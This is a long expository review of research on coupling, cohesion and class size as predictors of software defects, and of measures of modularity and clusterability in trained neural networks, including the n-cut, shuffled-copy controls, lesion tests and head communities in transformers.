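Tahir, Bennin and colleagues (2021) disputed that advice in *Does class size matter?*. They considered the Sobel test weak, partly because it assumes a normal distribution, which such data rarely follow. They instead used bootstrapping, which repeats the calculation on thousands of random resamples of the data to see how much the result varies. Their data covered 23 open-source and commercial Java systems, with 11,444 classes and 6,603 defects.

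They tested for two different roles that size might play. In mediation, a metric's total association with defects splits into an indirect part that runs through size and a direct part that remains when size is held fixed. In moderation, size changes the strength of the association, so that coupling might matter more in large classes than in small ones, for instance. The test for moderation adds a product term to the regression. With *π* as the probability of a defect, *M* as the metric and *S* as size,

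log(*π* / (1 − *π*)) = *β*₀ + *β*₁*M* + *β*₂ log *S* + *β*₃ *M* log *S*

and size is a moderator if *β*₃ differs from zero.

Tahir and colleagues reported mediation for CBO in 13 of the 23 systems, both when they predicted the number of defects and when they predicted only whether a class had any. For every other metric, they found mediation in fewer than half the systems. For WMC, they found it in 2 systems when predicting the number of defects. Moderation was also inconsistent across systems. It appeared most often for fan-out, the number of classes that a class refers to, in 10 systems for the number of defects and 9 for their presence. *Revisiting the size effect in software fault prediction models* (2018), an earlier paper by Tahir and two co-authors, had found moderation for WMC and CBO in most of the systems it covered, but the larger study found little for either. Tahir and colleagues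 concluded that size has no consistent effect on most of the metrics, and that researchers should control for it only in systems where a test finds an effect.

The mediation counts do not support this conclusion, because of the rule behind them. Tahir and colleagues counted a system only if the metric's direct effect remained significant with size in the model. If size absorbed the whole association, they recorded no mediation. Their results for the number of defects in Mylyn, one of the Eclipse projects, show what this does:

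| Metric | Total effect | Part through size | Direct part | Recorded as mediation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBO | 0.00645 | 0.00501 | 0.00144 | Yes |
| RFC | 0.00168 | 0.00171 | −0.00003 (not significant) | No |
| WMC | 0.00374 | 0.00427 | −0.00053 (not significant) | No |

Size accounts for about 78% of CBO's association and all of RFC's and WMC's, yet only CBO counts as mediated by size. A system may be missing from the tally because size explained none of the association or because it explained all of it. WMC's low count is therefore compatible with the framework study, in which WMC lost its association completely.

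In at least 13 of 23 systems, the coupling metric CBO was still associated with defects even with class size in the model. Chance alone would produce about one such system. Together with the 85-class study, this makes it likely that CBO often provides some information about defects that size does not, even if size accounts for much of their raw association.

It also suggests that the advice to control for size only after a positive test is risky. In Mylyn, these tests detected neither mediation nor moderation for WMC, so a team that followed the advice would leave size out of its model and credit WMC with an association that size accounts for entirely. In 1999, El Emam and colleagues warned against the similar shortcut of ignoring size whenever its own link to faults was not significant. They pointed out that failing to detect a difference in size between faulty and sound classes is not evidence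 that there is none.

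## Dependency graphs of whole programs as predictors of defects

A class coupled to five others has a CBO of 5, whether those five are little used or the rest of the program depends on them. Telling these cases apart requires measures computed on a graph of the whole program, with modules as nodes and dependencies as edges. Of all the software research on coupling, the work on these graphs is closest in form to the work on neural networks.

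### Windows Server 2003 and the replications

The best-known attempt is Zimmermann and Nagappan's *Predicting Defects using Network Analysis on Dependency Graphs* (2008). The nodes of their graph were the binaries of Windows Server 2003 (the compiled files that make up the operating system), because a binary was the smallest unit to which they could trace a defect. The edges were dependencies between binaries, such as calls and shared data. They computed about 60 measures of this graph using social network analysis, a set of methods for studying ties between people.

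Some of these measures describe a node's immediate neighborhood. Suppose binary A depends on B, C and D, and B also depends on C. A has three neighbors, which could have 3 × 2 = 6 directed ties among them but have only one, so the density of the neighborhood is 1/6. Two of the three pairs of neighbors have no direct tie, so A has a brokerage of 2. Other measures describe a node's position in the whole graph. Betweenness, for example, depends on how many of the shortest paths between other nodes pass through the node. The number of neighbors is almost the same as CBO, but the other measures add information that CBO doesn't give.

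Zimmermann and Nagappan fitted models to a random two-thirds of the binaries, used them to predict post-release defects in the remaining third, and repeated this 300 times. Models using the network measures predicted defects about 10% better than those using complexity metrics computed from the code, a small but statistically significant advantage.

Premraj and Herzig (2011), in *Network versus Code Metrics to Predict Defects*, repeated the study on two releases each of three open-source Java projects: JRuby, ArgoUML and Eclipse. They worked with source files instead of binaries. With random splits of a single release, network measures predicted defects better than code metrics on every project, by 20–25%. This advantage disappeared when they fitted models to one release and predicted defects in the next, which is what a company would need to do. It also disappeared in nearly every test in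 which they trained on one project and predicted defects in another.

A likely reason, which they did not test, is that a random split puts neighboring files in both the training and test sets. Many network measures depend on where a file is in the graph, so a model could learn that one region of this release has many defects and predict defects in test files from the same region. This pattern would be much less useful for prediction once the developers had moved on to another part of the program. This explanation would also fit their finding that no network measure was consistently among the most influential across projects.

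Other replications gave conflicting results about project size. Premraj and Herzig got better results on small projects than on Eclipse, but they report that Tosun and colleagues found network measures had no significant predictive power on small projects. Bird and colleagues confirmed the benefit of network measures on Windows Vista and Eclipse. But they predicted defects in whole Eclipse plug-ins, which can contain several hundred files, and added measures of who had worked on which component.

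In *Revisiting the Impact of Dependency Network Metrics on Software Defect Prediction*, Gong, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2022) reviewed eight earlier studies, found no consensus, and ran a larger comparison on 30 versions of nine open-source projects. They used 64 network metrics and 54 code metrics, where Premraj and Herzig had used only eight code metrics. The table shows how often network metrics improved on code metrics alone by a statistically significant difference of at least medium size in two tasks. The first task is to tell defective files from clean ones, and the second is to rank files so that someone reading them in order finds many defects in few lines.

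| Where the model was tested | Telling files apart, code and network metrics together | Ranking files, network metrics alone |
|---|---|---|
| Same release | 19 of 30 versions | 21 of 30 |
| Later release of the same project | 9 of 21 | 5 of 21 |
| Different project | 0 of 30 | 2 of 30 |

Premraj and Herzig had found the same pattern. The drop in the last row may be partly due to a change of method, since Gong and colleagues used naive Bayes for predictions across projects and a random forest for the others. Naive Bayes treats every metric as independent evidence, so adding 64 metrics that overlap heavily could easily make its predictions worse. Across projects, the measures of a file's place in the whole graph did better without the neighborhood measures, with clear improvements on 10 of the 30 versions in both tasks.

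The larger set of code metrics also changed the result within a release, where network metrics alone were clearly better than code metrics at telling files apart in only 4 of 30 versions. Part of the advantage in the 2011 study therefore probably came from its short list of code metrics. But the 54 code metrics include lines of code, so the 19 versions in the first row are evidence that the graph contains information about defects that size does not. Gong and colleagues found that network metrics helped in five of the nine combinations of three prediction tasks and three test settings, in some cases only marginally. More recent work, such as *DeMuVGN* (2024), trains a graph neural network on the dependencies themselves.

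### Why cohesion and coupling can rise together

The defect studies score individual nodes. One can also use the graph to judge a division of the program into groups, which is what researchers usually want to do with a neural network. Lethbridge and Anquetil, in *Experiments with Coupling and Cohesion Metrics in a Large System*, did this for a telecommunications system of about 4,500 files. They gave each pair of files a similarity between 0 and 1, in three versions based on the data types the files refer to, the variables they use, or the routines they call. For a group *P* of *m* files, with *n* files outside it,

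Coh(*P*) = [2 / (*m*(*m* − 1))] Σ Sim(*p*ᵢ, *p*ⱼ), over all pairs inside *P*

Coup(*P*) = [1 / (*mn*)] Σ Sim(*p*ᵢ, *o*ⱼ), over all pairs with one file inside *P* and one outside

Cohesion is the average similarity between files in the group, and coupling is the average similarity between files in the group and files outside it. The baseline is the average similarity over all pairs of files in the system, and both measures should be close to it for a random group.

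Lethbridge and Anquetil compared 11 ways of dividing the system into subsystems. Experts drew up one, others came from the system's configuration records, and programs generated the rest from shared data, routine calls or abbreviations in file names. Cohesion was above the baseline, as hoped, but coupling was usually slightly above it too. Divisions with more cohesion also tended to have more coupling, with a correlation of 0.86, 0.57 or 0.53 depending on the version of similarity.

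They attributed this to files that are connected to everything, such as utilities. In an invented system of 100 files, any two ordinary files have a similarity of 0.1, and one utility file has a similarity of 0.5 with every other file. The baseline is 0.108. Any four ordinary files have a cohesion of 0.10 and a coupling of 0.10. If the utility replaces one of the four, cohesion rises to 0.30 and coupling to 0.20. Both are well above the baseline, although these four files are no more related to each other than any other four that include the utility.

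When files in different groups have different numbers of ties, a group with higher cohesion can also have higher coupling. A designer who follows one half of the rule "high cohesion, low coupling" may therefore violate the other half. High cohesion alone is also poor evidence of a good module, since the group may simply contain well-connected files. The 1974 advice to reduce coupling by raising cohesion works when a designer moves the boundary between groups and leaves the ties unchanged.

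The finding can generalize only so far, though. If a division covers every file, and pairs inside the groups are more similar than average, then pairs in different groups must be less similar than average. The average subsystem's coupling can still exceed the baseline if small, well-connected subsystems count as much as large ones, or if the division leaves out some files, as the experts' did.

Lethbridge and Anquetil also examined an existing quality score, cohesion minus coupling. Coupling values were so much smaller than cohesion values that the score mostly followed cohesion, and it even tended to rise with coupling. They therefore rescaled both measures so that 0 was the baseline and 1 was the highest value possible in the system. The rescaled score behaved more as expected, but it ranked the experts' subsystems last of the 11 and those from the configuration records next to last. Either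 the experts had divided the system badly, or the score doesn't measure what they were trying to achieve. Lethbridge and Anquetil had no defect records or other outcome data to settle this, and suggested adjusting the weights of the two terms to match engineers' opinions.

### Graph modularity on source code

Graph modularity, or *Q*, addresses the problem of the utility file because it compares the number of connections inside groups with the number expected from how well connected each node is. Xiang, Pan and colleagues (2019) computed it for 12 open-source Java systems in *Measuring Software Modularity Based on Software Networks*. Their nodes were methods and fields, and an edge's weight was the number of times one method called another or used a field. The groups were the programmers' own classes, so *Q* measured how well those classes matched the connections. It ranged from 0.24 for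 JFreeChart, a charting library, to 0.51 for Struts, a web framework.

Xiang and colleagues validated the metric in three ways, none of which involved defects. They first checked it against nine properties that Elaine Weyuker had proposed for measures of program complexity, and concluded that it satisfied seven and that the other two did not apply. Most of these properties are easy to satisfy. One requires only that two different programs can have different scores, and another that renaming a program does not change its score. They also timed the computation, which took under a minute even for the largest systems.

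The remaining check used five pairs of tiny programs, each 34 to 174 lines long. Both programs in a pair did the same job, but only one used a design pattern, a standard solution to a common design problem. *Q* was lower with the pattern in all five pairs, falling from 0.27 to 0.20 in one pair and from 0.16 to 0.12 in another. Xiang and colleagues took this as confirmation that design patterns can harm modularity. But programmers generally use design patterns to improve a program, so the result could also mean that *Q* is lower for better designs. Telling which reading is right would require an outcome measured independently of the graph, such as defects or the cost of later changes.

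The scores may also depend on how much of each program the graph includes. The Struts graph has 5,089 nodes but only 3,301 edges, so it must have at least 1,788 separate pieces. Xiang and colleagues left out classes from imported libraries, and a method that works mainly through such a library may have no edges. Since *Q* gives one number for an entire program, it cannot identify which class is likely to be faulty. Testing it against defects would require many comparable programs, and 12 systems that differ in size and purpose would be too few to detect anything but a very strong association.

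### Change history as a rival

All the metrics so far describe the code at one moment. Process metrics describe how people produced it: how many commits (recorded changes) a file has had, how many developers worked on it, and how many lines they added or deleted. Rahman and Devanbu, in *How, and Why, Process Metrics Are Better* (2013), compared 14 of these with 54 code metrics, including coupling, lack of cohesion and inheritance depth. They trained models on one release and tested them on the next, using 85 releases of 12 open-source Java projects.

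Rahman and Devanbu found that process metrics predicted defects significantly better than code metrics with all four learning methods they tried, and that adding the code metrics brought no further improvement. Models built on code metrics gave a randomly chosen defective file a higher predicted risk than a clean one about 80% of the time. But a team that read only the 20% of the code these models ranked riskiest would find few more defects than if it read 20% chosen at random.

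They found that this happens because code metrics barely change between releases. The rank correlation of a typical code metric with itself from one release to the next was about 0.96. Defects appear in different places as developers work on different parts of a program, but a model based on code metrics keeps flagging the same files. Those files tended to be large, with relatively few defects per line. A programmer who replaces a safe text-copying function with an unsafe one introduces a defect without changing any of the usual code metrics, though the change appears in the file's history.

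Process metrics that changed little had the same weakness. Five of the 14, including the experience of a file's main author, were almost as stable as the code metrics, and a model using only these five got about 80% of pairs right. Models using five of the more changeable process metrics got over 90% right.

Part of this advantage may come from the study's design. Rahman and Devanbu counted a file as defective if developers fixed a defect in it during a release, and they also counted commits release by release. Since a fix is itself a commit, every file counted as defective must have at least one commit if the two counts cover the same period.

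The largest comparison, *Revisiting Process versus Product Metrics* (Majumder, Mody and Menzies, 2020), covers 722,471 commits from 700 Java projects on GitHub. In the median project, the best models based on process metrics ranked a defective file above a clean one 95% of the time, compared with 54% for code metrics. Random guessing would give 50%.

The way Majumder and colleagues built their data may explain why the 54% is so far below the earlier 80%. Each buggy version of a file appears again in its repaired version, labeled as clean. A repair often alters only a few lines, so the two versions can have nearly identical code metrics and opposite labels. This tests whether a metric can tell a file before a repair from the same file afterwards, which coupling metrics were never meant to do. Four of the six previous comparisons that Majumder and colleagues reviewed also favored process metrics,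 but the gap probably exaggerates how badly code metrics do at finding risky files.

Majumder and colleagues also found that the ranking of individual metrics by importance changed dramatically between small sets of projects and the full 700. This casts doubt on any claim, based on a handful of systems, that coupling is the most important metric. Some process metrics also add little. Madeyski and Jureczko (2015) found that adding the number of modified lines to a set of code metrics produced a significant but small improvement in predictions. *How Far We Have Progressed in the Journey*, which examined predictions from one project to another, found that models using only module size did as well as most published methods or better.

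### What the software record supports

In many systems, coupling is associated with defects even after controlling for size. Measures taken from the whole graph sometimes improve prediction further, mostly within the release used to fit the model. The evidence for cohesion is much weaker, and none of these studies tested a score for an entire division of a program, such as *Q*, against defects.

We can infer little about neural networks from the success of process metrics. Code metrics did worse than process metrics because developers kept changing the code and defects kept moving, whereas a network's weights stay fixed once training ends. The difference between testing within a release and testing on the next one is more relevant to neural networks. A graph measure that identifies important neurons in one trained network might depend on that network's peculiarities, like the software network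 metrics tested on a random split of one release. Researchers can easily check this by training the same design again from different random weights and testing whether the measure still works.

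## Clustering the weights of trained networks

Xiang and colleagues computed *Q* for Java programs using the classes into which programmers had already sorted the methods. The neurons of a trained network have no such grouping, so researchers have to find groups before they can score them. Daniel Filan and several colleagues did this in papers from 2020 and 2021, and the work became a chapter of his Berkeley doctoral thesis, *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks* (Filan, 2024). They called a network clusterable if its neurons divide into groups with strong connections inside the groups and weak connections between them, which amounts to high cohesion and low coupling, using weights as the measure of dependence.

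The method uses only the weights, without running the network or using any data, so in principle it could divide a network into parts before anyone knows what the parts do.

### From weights to groups

Every neuron, including the inputs and output scores, becomes a node in a graph, so the digit reader from earlier would have 784 + 100 + 10 = 894 nodes. An edge joins two neurons in adjacent layers, and its weight is the absolute value of the network's weight between them, so a weight of −3 counts as much as one of 3. The graph leaves out the constants *b*ⱼ. In convolutional networks, which process images by sliding small filters across them, a node is a channel (the output of one filter), and the weight of the edge between two channels is the sum of the absolute values of the filter numbers that connect them.

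Filan and colleagues scored a division into groups *X*₁, …, *X*ₖ by its normalized cut, or n-cut:

n-cut = Σᵢ *W*(*X*ᵢ, rest) / vol(*X*ᵢ)

*W*(*X*ᵢ, rest) is the total weight of the edges that leave group *i*. The volume vol(*X*ᵢ) is the sum of the edge weights at each neuron in the group, so an edge inside the group counts twice, once from each end.

Suppose a network has neurons A and B in one layer and C and D in the next. The weights from A to C and from B to D are 1, and the weights from A to D and from B to C are 0.1. The edges leaving the group {A, C} have a total weight of 0.2. Each neuron in the group has edges totaling 1.1, so the group's volume is 2.2 and its share of the n-cut is 0.2 / 2.2, or about 0.09. The group {B, D} has the same share, so the n-cut is about 0.18. If all four weights are 0.55 instead, the total weight in the graph is unchanged, but the edges leaving each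 group now total 1.1 out of a volume of 2.2, and the n-cut is 1.

A group's share of the n-cut is also a probability. In a long random walk from neuron to neuron, where each edge is chosen with probability proportional to its weight, the share is the fraction of steps starting inside the group that leave it. That fraction is 9% in the first network and 50% in the second.

Finding the division with the lowest n-cut is computationally infeasible for large graphs, so Filan and colleagues used an approximate method called spectral clustering. Put the edge weights in a matrix *A* and each neuron's total edge weight on the diagonal of a matrix *D*. The algorithm solves

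(*D* − *A*)*u* = *λDu*

and keeps the *k* solutions *u* with the smallest *λ*. Each solution gives every neuron a number, and strongly linked neurons tend to get similar numbers. The *k* numbers serve as a neuron's coordinates, and a standard algorithm called *k*-means groups the neurons that lie close together. In the four-neuron example with *k* = 2, one solution gives every neuron the same number. The other gives 1 to A and C and −1 to B and D, which separates the two groups correctly.

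The main experiments divided each network into 12 groups, and others repeated the analysis of small pruned networks with 2, 4, 7 and 10 groups. The n-cut depends heavily on the number of groups, so scores for different numbers of groups are not comparable. For example, if all weights were equal and each of 12 groups had an equal share of every layer, eleven-twelfths of each group's weight would be on connections to other groups, and the n-cut would be 11.

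### Comparing a network with shuffled copies

Filan and colleagues distinguished two kinds of clusterability. Absolute clusterability is the n-cut itself, which they compared with the n-cuts of randomly initialized networks. To measure relative clusterability, they compared each trained network with copies of itself in which they had shuffled the weights within each layer. They made 50 copies of most networks and 100 of the largest ones, ran spectral clustering again on each copy, and counted how many had a higher n-cut than the original.

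The four-neuron network shows why the copies are necessary. Its weights (1, 1, 0.1 and 0.1) have six possible arrangements. In two of them, each neuron has one strong edge, and the best two-group n-cut is 0.18. In the other four, a single neuron has both strong edges, and the best n-cut is 1.05. The average is 0.76, well below the value of 1 for equal weights, even though the weights are arranged at random. Uneven weights alone can therefore make a network look clusterable. A third of the arrangements also have the same n-cut as the original, so the test could never detect clustering in a network this small. Real networks have so many possible arrangements that a random one is very unlikely to match the original.

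Shuffling rules out any explanation based on the number of neurons, the number of layers or the collection of weights in each layer, including how many are zero. It also controls for size better than researchers studying class size could, because a shuffled copy is exactly the same size as the original, while El Emam and colleagues had to estimate the effect of size with a regression.

Evanco's objection about causal order still applies to the collection of weights, because training produces it. Pruning sets many small weights to zero, and the few strong connections left may happen to separate into groups. An engineer would then have separable parts, but shuffled copies with the same few strong weights may separate equally well, in which case the network would not count as relatively clusterable. Absolute clusterability is therefore the better measure of whether a network can be split, while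 relative clusterability better shows whether training arranged the weights in groups.

The shuffling control leaves several explanations open. Shuffling does not preserve each neuron's total weight, so a trained network may differ from its shuffled copies because a few neurons are connected to almost everything, like the utility files in the telecommunications system. A stricter control from network science swaps the ends of edges while keeping each node's number of edges, and *Transformer Connectomics* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) includes it among its tests. Shuffling also breaks up sets of near-duplicate neurons, so a network with many duplicates may appear more clusterable than its shuffled copies. The control is also a graph of weights, so it shares the weaknesses of all such graphs. For example, rescaling a neuron can change the n-cut without changing the network's function.

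### Which networks were clusterable

Trained networks were often more clusterable than randomly initialized ones in absolute terms. Relative clusterability depended on how the network was trained. Pruning promoted it, as did dropout, which switches off a random selection of neurons at each training step. Small networks trained with one or both techniques on images of digits or clothing were typically relatively clusterable, and often had a lower n-cut than all 50 of their shuffled copies. Penalizing large weights increased relative clusterability only in some cases.

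The results were more consistent for larger networks. Filan and colleagues trained a mid-sized network from the VGG family of convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes. With both dropout and pruning, it reliably beat all 50 of its copies. They also tested VGG, ResNet and Inception networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. These reliably beat at least 99 of their 100 copies.

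Beating 99 copies out of 100 is strong evidence of a difference, but it doesn't show how large the difference is. In a network with millions of weights, chance variations tend to average out and the copies should have very similar n-cuts, so a network could beat them all with an n-cut only slightly lower than theirs. In 2020, Filan and colleagues remarked that trained networks remained rather monolithic. This is compatible with their statistical results, because a network can be more separable than almost any random rearrangement of its weights and still have most of each group's weight leading out of the group.

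They also tried to find out which tasks produce clusters. In their "halves" datasets, each image has two pictures side by side, squeezed to half their width. In one version the label is the last digit of the sum of the two digits shown, so a network could recognize each digit separately and then combine the results. A similar dataset for convolutional networks put the two pictures in separate color channels. Other experiments mixed images of lines with images of digits, either in every class or with five classes for each. If clusters reflected the natural parts of a task, these datasets should have shown when to expect them. According to Filan, the results were ambiguous and no simple theory predicted them.

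In experiments that included random data, clusterability was associated with reducing the error on the training examples. The clusters therefore seem to come from fitting the data, but they may not correspond to subtasks a person would recognize. Filan and colleagues also added a penalty to the loss to encourage a low n-cut, which worked for fully connected networks but failed for convolutional ones.

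### Whether the clusters do anything

A low n-cut is evidence only of structural modularity. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) tested for functional specialization. They divided small networks into 16 clusters and ImageNet networks into 32, using either the weights or the correlations between neurons' activity. Because layers at different depths do different things, they split each cluster into groups by layer and compared each group with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.

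They looked for two properties. A group is important if the network needs it, and coherent if its neurons respond to related things. There were four measures:

- **Importance:** the fall in accuracy after a lesion, which sets all weights into and out of the group to zero.
- **Coherence by class:** the difference between the class that a lesion harms most and the class it harms least.
- **Coherence by joint excitation:** how strongly a single image can activate the whole group, when an algorithm adjusts the image's pixels for that purpose.
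- **Coherence by output:** how confidently the network assigns this image to one class.

Hod and colleagues summarized the results for each measure in two ways. First, they ranked each group among its random rivals, converted the rank to a fraction *p* that is small for groups near the top, and computed the Fisher statistic, −(1/*n*) Σ log *p*, over all *n* groups. Chance gives 0.98, and higher values usually mean that more groups rank near the top than chance would produce. Second, they computed the effect measure, which describes the typical group by averaging 2*x* / (*x* + *μ*), where *x* is a group's score and *μ* is the mean score of its random rivals. A value of 1 means no difference. For a single group, 1.2 means a score about 1.5 times that of its rivals, and 0.68 means about half.

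The table shows results for clusters found from the weights of the whole network. MNIST is the standard set of handwritten digits.

| Network | Importance: Fisher statistic | Importance: effect | Class coherence: effect | Joint excitation: effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 2.13 | 1.12 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | 1.29 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50 | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.87 |
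| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 | 1.21 | 0.79 | 1.04 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | 1.06 |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 1.42 | 0.93 | 0.96 | Not reported |

The Fisher statistics for importance are all above chance, so clustering finds some groups that matter more than random ones. But in three of the five networks with lesion results, the typical group matters less than a random group. The two summaries can differ because the Fisher statistic gives extra weight to the highest-ranking groups. It can exceed 0.98 even when more groups rank near the bottom than near the top.

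Hod and colleagues counted this as a success because a method that finds a few specialized groups is useful for deciding where to look. But differences in connection strength could also explain the result, since the random groups match the clusters in size and layer but not in how strongly their neurons are connected. If clustering puts strongly connected neurons in one group and weakly connected ones in another, lesions to the first group will do more damage than lesions to random groups, and lesions to the second will do less, even if neither group has a specialized function. Ruling this out would require random groups that also match the clusters in total weight.

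The clusters mostly failed to show coherence by class. Lesioning them usually spread the damage more evenly over the classes than lesioning random groups did. In the fully connected network and VGG-16, lesioning the typical cluster did more damage overall than lesioning random groups, but the damage differed less between classes, so weak lesions don't fully explain the failure there. Coherence by output was also significant in almost no conditions. The classes may be the wrong subtasks to look for, because a group that detects edges or textures would help with all of them. But an engineer would want a lesion to remove one ability and spare the others, and the test found little evidence that lesioning clusters of weights does this.

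Joint excitation gave better results, and Hod and colleagues concluded that the clusters were coherent with respect to features of the input. The effects are small when the clusters come from the weights, at most about 1.10 even when each layer is clustered separately. They are much larger in the CIFAR-10 network when the clusters come from activity, at 1.33 and 1.38. This is unsurprising, because neurons that tend to be active together should be easy to activate together.

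Hod and colleagues used the halves data to train networks to add the two digits in an image, then clustered the first-layer neurons. Nearly every cluster responded mainly to one half of the image, and random groups of neurons were less selective. These clusters matched a division that makes sense to a person, but the task was designed to have one, and it was visible in the first layer, where each neuron connects directly to pixels on the left or right.

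### Near-copies of neurons

Dropout may have promoted clusterability for a reason that has little to do with modules. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, trained 270 small networks on MNIST with different amounts of dropout and different weight penalties, and analyzed the 249 that reached at least 80% accuracy. They measured how similarly each pair of neurons in a layer behaved, and searched for the grouping with the highest *Q*. Dropout raised *Q* more than any other technique, although they had expected it to lower *Q* by spreading functions over many neurons.

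The number of clusters hardly changed, so the increase came from neurons within a cluster becoming more alike. Lange and colleagues concluded that dropout makes neurons into near-copies of each other, perhaps so that when one is switched off another can supply the same information. They suggested that this might also explain the effect of dropout on the n-cut, but did not test it on graphs of weights. The explanation is plausible because near-copies have strong connections to the same neurons in the layers before and after, so spectral clustering would tend to group them. Such duplication would not make a network more modular, just as pasting copies of a method into a class does not make a program more modular.

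Near-copies could also produce some of the results of Hod and colleagues. Lesioning a cluster removes all the copies at once, while lesioning a random group leaves some intact, so the cluster looks important. One image can also excite all the copies, so the cluster looks coherent. Hod and colleagues raised this possibility but gave two reasons to doubt that it explained everything. Clusters based on activity should pick up copies more readily than clusters based on weights, but they were not reliably more important or coherent. And clusters in CIFAR-10 networks trained without dropout or weight penalties, which should contain fewer copies, still showed some importance.

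The second argument is weaker for clusters based on weights. Training without dropout and weight penalties lowered their Fisher statistic for importance from 1.50 to 1.27 when the whole network was clustered at once, and from 1.15 to 0.94, slightly below chance, when each layer was clustered separately. The effect measures rose from 0.68 to 1.03 and from 0.81 to 0.99, respectively, so the typical group went from clearly less important than a random one to about equally important. The published joint excitation figures for networks trained this way are almost identical to the lesion figures, apparently by mistake, so they cannot settle the question.

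Lange and colleagues also found that the clusters depend on what counts as similar behavior. When they grouped neurons by their responses to inputs and then by their effects on the output, the two groupings agreed very little, and training reduced the disagreement only slightly. Dividing software into classes by the data they handle may also give different classes than dividing it by the services they perform, but a programmer chooses between the two and writes the choice down. The graph that Filan and colleagues used treats incoming and outgoing weights alike, so its clusters may be a compromise between two groupings that don't match.

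### What later work changed

By 2024 Filan's view was that the clusters appeared to play some functional role, but that it was unclear what that role was. He also doubted that the graph should have one node per neuron, and suggested that the nodes be combinations of neurons that are easier to interpret. *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, a 2025 paper that trained networks to have separate clusters, likewise found that the clusters were not obviously specialized.

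The original method also did not cover transformers, the networks behind current language models. Their attention layers move information between the words of a text, and it isn't obvious how to turn such a layer into a weighted graph. Recent studies avoid the problem by using attention heads as nodes. A head is a unit within a layer that computes which earlier words to take information from. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) links two of the 144 heads in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, when at least one of three possible channels between them passes a selection step. The largest connected part of the graph has 133 heads and 717 links, and a standard algorithm divided it into five communities with a *Q* of 0.283.

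That score is weak evidence of structure, because an algorithm that searches for the best grouping finds a positive *Q* even in a random graph. A standard approximation gives about 0.27 for a random graph with 133 nodes and 717 links of equal weight. The contents of the communities are more informative. All five induction heads, which continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text, were in the same community for every random seed tried. Random assignment to communities of these sizes would put five given heads together about 0.2% of the time. However, heads of the same kind are often in neighboring layers, so depth might account for some of this grouping.

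Li and colleagues checked their clustering against a known grouping in Llama-3.1-8B, a more recent language model whose designers made each set of four heads share some of their weights. They clustered the heads by correlations in their activity. On average, 79.5% of a set fell in the same community, compared with 68.5% when they shuffled the community labels within each layer. The method can therefore detect a real division, at least one that the designers built in.

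The work closest in purpose to the original does not use weights. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) ran Llama-3.1-8B on ten million prompts and used gradients to estimate which neurons contributed most to each prediction. They linked neurons that contributed to the same prompts more often than their individual frequencies would predict, so that neurons active everywhere would not dominate the graph. They then tested each community in the graph by ablation on new prompts. Removing the community had to change the prediction substantially, and keeping it while removing nearly all other neurons of the same type in the tested layers had to leave the prediction largely intact.

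One community that passed has six neurons in six layers and makes the model favor words that start with a vowel after "an". Removing six random neurons instead of these changed almost nothing. This result is much better evidence of a module than a low n-cut, but such communities account for only a small part of what the model does. For 10.3% of new prompts, Shilov and colleagues found a community that explained the contribution of at least one layer, and for 3.3% they found one that explained the contributions of at least twelve.

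## Forcing parts of a network apart and testing whether they specialize

Filan and colleagues looked for clusters in networks that nobody had tried to divide, and those networks were still rather monolithic. A network with a much sharper division might have parts with clearly separate functions. Researchers can test this by choosing which connections a network has and then training it. None of the software studies ran a comparable experiment on coupling.

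### Two subnetworks and one bit

Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, built a network from two 100-neuron subnetworks. Each subnetwork receives an image of a handwritten digit. If both digits are odd or both are even, the correct answer is one of the two digits, and otherwise it is the other. The obvious way to divide the work is for each subnetwork to recognize its own digit and pass on only whether it is odd or even, which takes one bit.

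The subnetworks are recurrent. The network runs for five steps, and each neuron's activity depends partly on the activity of other neurons at the previous step. Every neuron connects to every neuron in its own subnetwork, but only a fraction *p* of the 10,000 possible connections in each direction between the subnetworks exists. Training can change which of these connections between subnetworks exist but can't increase their number. After the last step, each subnetwork produces ten scores, and the subnetwork with the highest single score decides the answer.

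To measure structural modularity, Béna and Goodman used *Q*, the share of connections inside groups minus the share expected by chance. For a network whose connections have a direction,

*Q* = (1/*M*) Σ (*A*ᵢⱼ − *s*ᵢ*r*ⱼ/*M*), over all pairs *i*, *j* in the same group

where *M* is the number of connections, and *A*ᵢⱼ is 1 if neuron *i* connects to neuron *j* and 0 if not. Neuron *i* sends *s*ᵢ connections and neuron *j* receives *r*ⱼ, so *s*ᵢ*r*ⱼ/*M* is the number expected between them if connections were random but every neuron kept its totals.

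For this network the formula becomes very simple. With *N* neurons in each subnetwork, there are 2*N*² connections inside the subnetworks and 2*pN*² between them, so the share inside is 1/(1 + *p*). All neurons have about the same number of connections, so half of the random connections would fall inside. Therefore

*Q* = 1/(1 + *p*) − 1/2 = (1/2)(1 − *p*)/(1 + *p*)

This is also one half minus the share of all connections that cross between the subnetworks.

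| *p* | Connections in each direction | Share of all connections that cross | *Q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 5,000 | 33% | 0.17 |
| 0.176 | 1,765 | 15% | 0.35 |
| 0.111 | 1,111 | 10% | 0.40 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1% | 0.49 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 0.01% | 0.4999 |

The maximum *Q* for *g* equal groups is 1 − 1/*g*, which is 0.5 for two groups. A *Q* of 0.35 is therefore high for this network, though it would be ordinary for a Java program with hundreds of classes.

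### Measuring what each subnetwork does

A subnetwork is specialized if it processes its own digit and not the other one. Béna and Goodman tried three indirect measures of this, because the subnetworks were trained only to do the whole task together and can't simply be tested on identifying a digit individually.

One measure freezes the subnetwork after the main training and trains new output weights to identify one of the two digits. With all 100 neurons as input, this worked very well even when the subnetwork's recurrent weights were random, because so many neurons hold plenty of information about the original image. The measure therefore adds a bottleneck of five neurons between the subnetwork and its outputs and retrains only the weights after the bottleneck.

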